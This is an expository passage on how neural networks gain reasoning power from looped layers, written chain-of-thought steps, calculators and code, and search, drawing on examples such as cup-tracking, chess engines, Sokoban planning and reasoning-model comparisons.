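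Looped transformers apply this design to language and other sequences. It suits any task that repeats the same operation, such as tracking the lamp with a push button by combining neighbouring inputs in repeated rounds of pairing. A looped network has to learn that operation only once. In an ordinary network each layer has to learn it separately, and if long sequences are rare in the training data, the layers needed only for long sequences will get little training.

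Looping doesn't help if the network lacks the facts it needs, because repeating layers adds no storage. The repeated operation must also stay accurate, because an error too small to matter after three rounds may ruin the result after fifty.

### Why written steps help

A chain of thought also runs the network repeatedly, but each pass writes a token that later passes can read. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out at least 1,000 dependent steps.

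A transformer of reasonable size probably has no exact shortcut for tracking five shuffled cups in one pass. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps of two cups, so a model that writes down the new arrangement after every swap needs a table of 1,200 entries. The table takes about 8,300 bits, or 2,300 parameters at 3.6 bits each, however long the sequence of swaps is.

Writing the steps down also changes what counts as a rare problem. Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 swaps are absent from any training set, but training can easily cover all 1,200 combinations of an arrangement and a swap. A model that has learned every step can then solve a sequence it has never seen, if it keeps track of its place and makes no mistakes.

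*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how much expressive power a transformer gains from writing a given number of intermediate steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems within reach of circuits of fixed depth |
| About log *n* | Little more |
| About *n* | Any automaton, including the five cups |
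| About *n*² | Whether one-way links connect one point to another |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer recovers what the machine has stored from the relevant earlier tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can reproduce *t* written steps in time roughly proportional to *t*² + *n*², so a short chain of thought cannot solve a problem that needs much more time than that.

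*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) likewise concludes that every automaton needs at most a number of steps proportional to the input's length. It adds that prompting a model to think step by step can help even when the worked examples in the prompt contain incorrect reasoning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from hints in the examples. The filler tokens in the arithmetic tests above can provide only part of that benefit, because they let the model do more in parallel but don't carry results from one token to the next.

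These theorems describe idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered design, and the comparison with a single pass depends on standard conjectures about computation. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) points out that theorists let inputs grow without limit, whereas real models can read only a fixed number of tokens, such as 256,000. The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

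Some problems, such as perfect play on an *n* × *n* chessboard, require a number of written steps that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. A chain of thought can improve a model's chess on an ordinary board, but the model still needs heuristics to judge the positions where its calculation stops.

### Calculators and code

A tool can supply an exact procedure that the network doesn't have to store or run. To use a calculator, a model has to recognise that a problem needs a calculation, copy the numbers correctly and read the result. These skills take some capacity, but apart from the extra copying, multiplying 100-digit numbers takes no more than multiplying short ones. The version of Gemini that could run code had this advantage in the addition tests above.

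Code is more flexible because the model can write the procedure itself. A path-finding program takes a few dozen lines and handles a rare maze as easily as a common one of the same size. The model needs only enough capacity to write the program, rather than enough layers to carry out the search, and short standard programs are common in training text.

A model with tools still has to turn a situation into a problem that a tool can solve. When o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, its mistake was choosing to subtract them, which a calculator would not have prevented. Tools also don't help when the program would never finish, such as the one for perfect chess. For open-ended work such as giving advice, a model has no exact program to write, although it can look up facts that it has no room to store.

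### Choosing which steps to try

Most searches are too large to complete, so a program needs some way to choose which options to examine. Suppose a chess position offers 30 legal moves at every turn. Looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. If a network keeps only the three moves it ranks highest at each turn, 729 lines remain, but the search will miss a winning move that the network ranks fourth.

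Leela Chess Zero uses a softer version of this method. The network gives each move a probability, and the search gives more visits to moves with a higher probability or a better predicted result. In a simplified case where the search divided its visits only by probability, a move rated at 0.1% would get about one visit in a thousand. A short search may therefore barely examine a winning sacrifice if the network gives it a low probability. A longer search will reach it, so extra computation reduces the effect of the network's probabilities.

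Longer search helps much less if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches. This is why more visits did not save KataGo's ring-shaped groups.

Search can also improve the move preferences that guide it. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's network trains on games that the program plays against itself, and learns to predict the share of visits that the search gave to each move in a position. Training thus stores the results of direct solution in the network as an amortised solution. Because the training positions come from self-play, the network gets the most practice on the kinds of positions its own games tend to reach. The problem distribution therefore affects which steps the program tries as well as which answers it gives.

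The same applies to written reasoning. A language model generates each step from learned probabilities, so a familiar approach is more likely to come first. This may partly explain o1-preview's difficulty with improbable sentences.

### Planning on unfamiliar problems

A learned planning method should carry over to new problems better than stored answers, and the Sokoban network provides a fairly clear test of this. It was trained only on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. Part of its output stage worked only at that size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a simpler one that handled any size, then tested the network on a public collection of levels.

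| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Longer than 10 in one direction | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Longer than 10 in both directions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Some of the solved levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes of any training level. The method evidently transfers further than stored familiar levels could explain. The decline with size is harder to interpret, because larger levels are usually more difficult even for a perfect method, and the replacement output was less accurate than the original.

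A simpler test avoids the first of these problems. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag corridors, which are long but offer almost no choice of route. The network solved every one up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much extra computation it was given. In their 2025 work, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. The planning method had been general enough for the larger board, but its signal was too weak to sustain a very long route, and training on small boards had never required a stronger one.

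The comparison between GPT-4 and o1-preview gives more limited evidence about language models trained to reason. Since o1-preview wrote far more for rare acronyms than for common ones, it may have closed the gap in accuracy partly by using more computation. The rare tasks had also appeared in ordinary text, so the comparison did not test a wholly unfamiliar kind of problem.

A stricter test would train several copies of one model to reason, each on a different set of subjects, and then test them all on a subject that none had been trained on. Limiting every answer to the same number of tokens would show whether the reasoning itself transfers or whether longer answers make up for unfamiliarity. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects closed only when the limit was high, the models would still depend on the problem distribution, but unfamiliar subjects would lead to more computation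 instead of more errors.
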